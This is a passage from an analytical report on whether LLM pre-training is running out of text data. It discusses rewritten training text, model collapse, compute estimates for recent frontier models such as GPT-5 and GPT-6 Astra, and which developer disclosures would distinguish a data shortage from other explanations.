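At every model size, the best mixture of original and rewritten text reached a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 percent when there was enough compute for three passes over the corpus to 71 percent when there was enough for 24. On question-answering tests, training on the original text alone gave better results when there was enough compute for up to six passes.

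Qin and colleagues compared pure repetition with a single pass over originals and paraphrases, whereas Roberts and colleagues let each mixture repeat the original text as well. Rewriting may therefore work better as a supplement to repetition than as a replacement for it. Their models trained only on original text got worse after about three epochs, sooner than carefully regularized models in other experiments, so a stronger baseline might narrow the gap. Rewriting also helped less on a different web collection.

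In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model, three times the size at which paraphrasing had been expected to stop helping. When 32 percent of the training text was rewritten, the model's average loss over 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte. A model trained with the same compute on fresh web text alone had a loss of 1.061. But a third of that improvement came from computer code, which the rewriting model had been trained on and the web corpus mostly lacked. On ordinary web text from C4, the two models had the same loss.

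### Can a model add information?

The code result illustrates a basic objection to generated text. A model learns about the world only through its training text, so its output depends only on that text and some random choices. In information-theoretic terms, if W is the world, T the training text and S the text generated by a model trained only on T, then T and S together contain no more information about W than T alone. For example, rewriting a corpus cannot reveal the boiling point of a compound that does not appear in the corpus.

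One solution is to use a generator trained on different data. Much published work does this, often unintentionally, by training small models on text from larger models with far broader training. This helps a developer who is catching up, but the developer of the most capable model has no model with broader training to draw on. Increasing the generator's size alone also seems to help only up to a point. Kang and colleagues found that text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement and did worse in one style. Other developers still use large rewriters. *RePro* (2025) describes a method called ReWire, in which a 70-billion-parameter model reasons step by step before rewriting.

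Another reply is that developers can add information from outside the model. For example, a developer can have the model write programs, run them, and keep those that pass their tests. The test results are information that was not in the training text. If one program in ten passes, learning that a particular one did provides 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of ten). Proof checkers, simulators and laboratory experiments can also provide such information. These checks can keep producing new information for as long as a developer pays for them, so this reply is the most serious challenge to premise 4 in mathematics and programming. They help much less in history or medicine, where no program can check whether a sentence is true.

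The information limit applies to a perfect learner, so it also leaves room for real models to improve. They miss much of what their text contains, and new wording can make it easier to learn. A model may retain a fact from one obscure sentence if the fact also appears as a question, a table entry and a tutorial step. Roberts and colleagues' same-size rewriters are good evidence for this because they had seen almost nothing beyond the original corpus. Self-distillation also works without an outside source. Rewriting can therefore lower the data-limited floor towards what a perfect learner could get from the text, but no further. Nobody knows how far below current models that limit lies.

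### Model collapse

Training on generated text might also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each of several later generations on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, because text sampled from a model often leaves out unlikely events, so later models never saw them. Errors also built up, and the models became steadily worse at predicting real text. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data in each generation's training set.

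Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the damage comes from throwing the old data away. Their theory uses linear regression. Suppose that fitting a model to one batch of data adds an independent error with variance v. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the errors add up, and after n generations the variance is n × v. If each generation instead adds its output to all the earlier data, the newest batch is only one nth of the total. Its error enters at 1/n of its size, and so at 1/n² of its variance. The total is

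v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.64 × v, however many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their loss rose when generated stories replaced the old data and stayed stable when the data accumulated.

A developer who adds rewritten text to a real corpus is in the second situation. Kang and colleagues found no signs of collapse after a single round of training on rewritten documents, but their results with generated textbooks resembled what the theory of collapse predicts. Developers have less control over text they collect from the web, where model-written pages are now mixed with human ones. To limit this problem, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023, which also excludes everything people have written since.

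## What frontier training runs show about a stall

If returns on pre-training are falling, the developers with the most compute should notice first. Since late 2024, some leading researchers have predicted that pre-training will run out of data, while others have reported some of the largest gains yet. The developers have published few of the figures needed to check either claim.

### Signs of a slowdown

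In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted the end of pre-training at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*, he argued that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep increasing compute, while data does not grow because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel. Text, unlike oil, costs almost nothing to copy, but The Decoder suggests that he was concerned about the knowledge in the text, which copying does not increase. His argument is premise 2. It is a forecast, not a measurement from a training run, and it does not settle how much more models could learn from the same text through repetition and better methods.

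Some headlines declared scaling dead in autumn 2024. Transformer describes reports that companies no longer saw large enough returns to keep expanding pre-training at the same pace. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm these reports because many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself judged the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

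GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered GPT model, which would have meant about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. That estimate covers all stages of the final training run, but the stages after pre-training probably took only about 1 percent of GPT-4.5's compute, so GPT-5's pre-training almost certainly used less compute than GPT-4.5's did.

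In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best competing models. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

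### Reports of continued gains

In a November 2025 post, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited the improvement from the company's Gemini 2.5 model to Gemini 3 to better pre-training and post-training. He rejected the belief that scaling was over, called the jump as big as any his team had seen, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Kellogg (2025), who reproduced the post on Bluesky, took it to mean that Gemini 3 was a much larger model. Other observers believed the two models had the same number of parameters.

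If Gemini 3 was much larger than its predecessor, its improvement suggests that enlarging a model still helps. If it was the same size, the pre-training gain came from more text, better text or a better method. A one-time gain from a better method would not show that adding compute will keep improving models.

OpenAI also began to emphasize pre-training again. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described a forthcoming model, code-named Spud, as a new pre-trained base that drew on about two years of research. He said that new models went from handling about 20 percent of a user's tasks to about 80 percent in December 2025, and he credited much of that leap to better base models. He added that a better base makes every later stage easier because the model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes when it practises solving problems.

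GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training, alignment and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It doesn't say how much each contributed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra came from a new pre-training run. Brockman declined to discuss its internal details and said that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips, wrote that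 400,000 GPUs were planned for what comes next.

These statements show that OpenAI still expects larger training runs to be worth the money. They come from people with models or chips to sell, and none of them separates the return on pre-training from the return on everything else.

### Whether the runs were large enough to run out of text

Astra's training compute can be estimated only roughly from the number of GPUs, because OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted or how much of it was pre-training. If each GPU performed 10^15 useful operations per second, 100,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

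The table shows how much text a 10^27-FLOP run would need, depending on pre-training's share of the compute. It uses D = √(C × M / 6), where D is the number of training tokens, C is the pre-training compute in FLOP, and M is the number of training tokens per parameter. An M of 20 is compute-optimal for a dense model, and 400 is typical of recent open models when only active parameters are counted.

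| Pre-training's share of the run | Tokens needed at M = 20 | Tokens needed at M = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18 trillion | 82 trillion |
| 50 percent | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 100 percent | 58 trillion | 258 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues' estimates imply about 100 trillion unique usable tokens of public text. At 20 tokens per parameter, even the largest run in the table would need no more than this. At 400 tokens per parameter, the two larger runs would have to repeat the text about two or three times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four epochs was nearly as good as training on fresh text, so we should expect little slowdown at this scale even if the argument for a stall is correct. Astra's success is therefore weak evidence against that argument.

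The disappointments of late 2024 are equally weak evidence of a stall caused by a lack of data. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. A compute-optimal dense model trained with that much compute needs 18 trillion tokens, about half the largest training set that an open developer has disclosed. Unless the companies were secretly training much larger models, the world's supply of text did not limit them.

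A single company could still have run short of data. Its collection may be much smaller than the public stock, and it may lack good text in particular fields. Good text is scarce in coding, for example, where GPT-4.5 reportedly fell behind. But if You is right that a smaller Anthropic model did better, the worldwide supply of code is very unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

### Other reasons for a smaller run

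OpenAI may have lacked the chips for a GPT-5 a hundred times the size of GPT-4. You estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27-FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have used around half the company's GPUs for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to run experiments and to serve its users, which by one estimate took 44 percent of its compute. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. According to another calculation, reported by Transformer, a run with 100 times that compute would take roughly 800,000 of the newer chips for a similar time, more than OpenAI had.

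Extra compute also began to produce larger gains per unit in post-training than in pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024, when new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes one, tripling post-training raises the total from 101 to 103, while tripling pre-training raises it to 301. A developer with limited chips would choose to triple post-training even if new text were unlimited.

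That advantage shrinks as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it from there would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits this prediction. Epoch AI also acknowledged that shortages of good pre-training data, or of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning, could be harder to overcome than it expected.

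OpenAI was also short of time, with competitors releasing better coding models. Adding reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more specially prepared data, and each experiment takes more time and compute on a larger model.

Running costs can also keep a model small. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI doesn't necessarily make a model as large as it can, because it has to run the model many times during reinforcement learning and then serve it to users. Developers over-train small models for the same reason. Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs mattered for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

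The compute in a final training run is also a poor guide to how much a company is investing. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. A company running out of text would probably also spend more on experiments, to find ways of learning more from the text it had, so a shortage of text may or may not have caused this shift.

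### Why fast progress doesn't show that pre-training still pays

Models have continued to improve quickly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. In March 2025, METR found that it had doubled about every seven months over the preceding six years.

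Growth in time horizons on software tasks would be strong evidence against a general halt in AI progress, but only weak evidence about pre-training. A time horizon measures the combined effect of pre-training, reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before they answer. Performance on software tasks is among the easiest to improve through reinforcement learning, because a program can check the results.

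GPT-5 shows that models can improve greatly without matching growth in pre-training. Epoch AI finds large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the tests differed because the older ones had become too easy. It also estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training could match one that cost $200 million to pre-train. The reduction varies by benchmark, but it is large enough to hide a complete halt in pre-training gains for a while.

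An outsider also can't just subtract the contribution of the later stages. Brockman says the stages multiply one another. If better pre-training makes reinforcement learning twice as effective, the additional gain depends on both stages. The cleanest comparison would apply identical later training to an old base model and a new one, then test both.

Even a single model's training compute is hard to define. Epoch AI notes that a developer could use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. The smaller model would then benefit from the larger one's pre-training, but the usual estimate of its training compute would leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A company could therefore release a series of small models without releasing the models from its largest pre-training runs.

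Outside estimates have gaps too. For several models, Epoch AI had too little information from developers to estimate training compute directly. It found many candidates for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP by looking for high benchmark scores. This method can miss a large run that produced a weak model, the kind that would matter most as evidence of a stall.

### What a data shortage would do to the loss

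A data shortage may at first barely affect the loss, and benchmark scores reflect it only indirectly. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, after a tenfold increase in compute, the loss was only 0.001 to 0.010 nats higher than it would have been with new text, depending on the constants. A developer would need precise measurements to detect that difference, and no user could notice it in a few conversations.

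Small differences in loss can still matter for what a model can do. A drop of 0.01 nats in average loss could mean that every token became 1 percent more probable, which nobody would notice. It could also mean that one token in 200 rose from a probability of 10 percent to 74 percent while the rest stayed the same. If those tokens are the results of calculations, the model has become much better at arithmetic.

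A disappointing model's loss may still have fallen as the scaling law predicted, with the improvement spread over tokens that users don't care about. A large jump in ability may come from a small drop in loss, or from post-training that doesn't lower the loss at all.

### Disclosures that would separate the explanations

Leading American developers rarely publish their base models' loss, how much unique text they trained on, or for how many epochs. Outsiders could distinguish the main explanations for a small or disappointing run if they had these figures, along with the compute used in each stage and the size of the model.

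| Explanation | What the figures would show |
|---|---|
| Shortage of text | More epochs, fewer unique tokens per parameter, and loss above the trend for fresh text |
| Shortage of chips | Usable text left over, and loss on the trend |
| Serving cost | A small model, many training tokens per parameter, and the loss expected for that size |
| Better returns from later stages | Compute moving to those stages, while further pre-training would still lower loss as predicted |
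| Ordinary diminishing returns | Loss on the trend, but smaller gains in ability than users expected |
| A flaw in the training method | Loss above the trend even with fresh text |

A developer's choice of model size may reflect more than one of these at once. The trend would have to come from smaller models trained in the same way on fresh text. Developers would also need to report loss on test documents written after all the training text had been collected, using bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

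A controlled experiment would be more informative than figures from one large run. The developer could train two identical models with the same compute, one on fresh text and the other on half as much text seen twice, as Muennighoff and colleagues did at smaller scale. For a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla law predicts no difference in loss if the second pass is as good as new text, and a difference of 0.009 to 0.016 nats, depending on the constants used, if it is worthless. Repeating the experiment with several model sizes and more epochs would show whether repeated text becomes less useful as models grow. Using small models would make the tests affordable, and the developer could publish the differences in loss without revealing what its training text contains.
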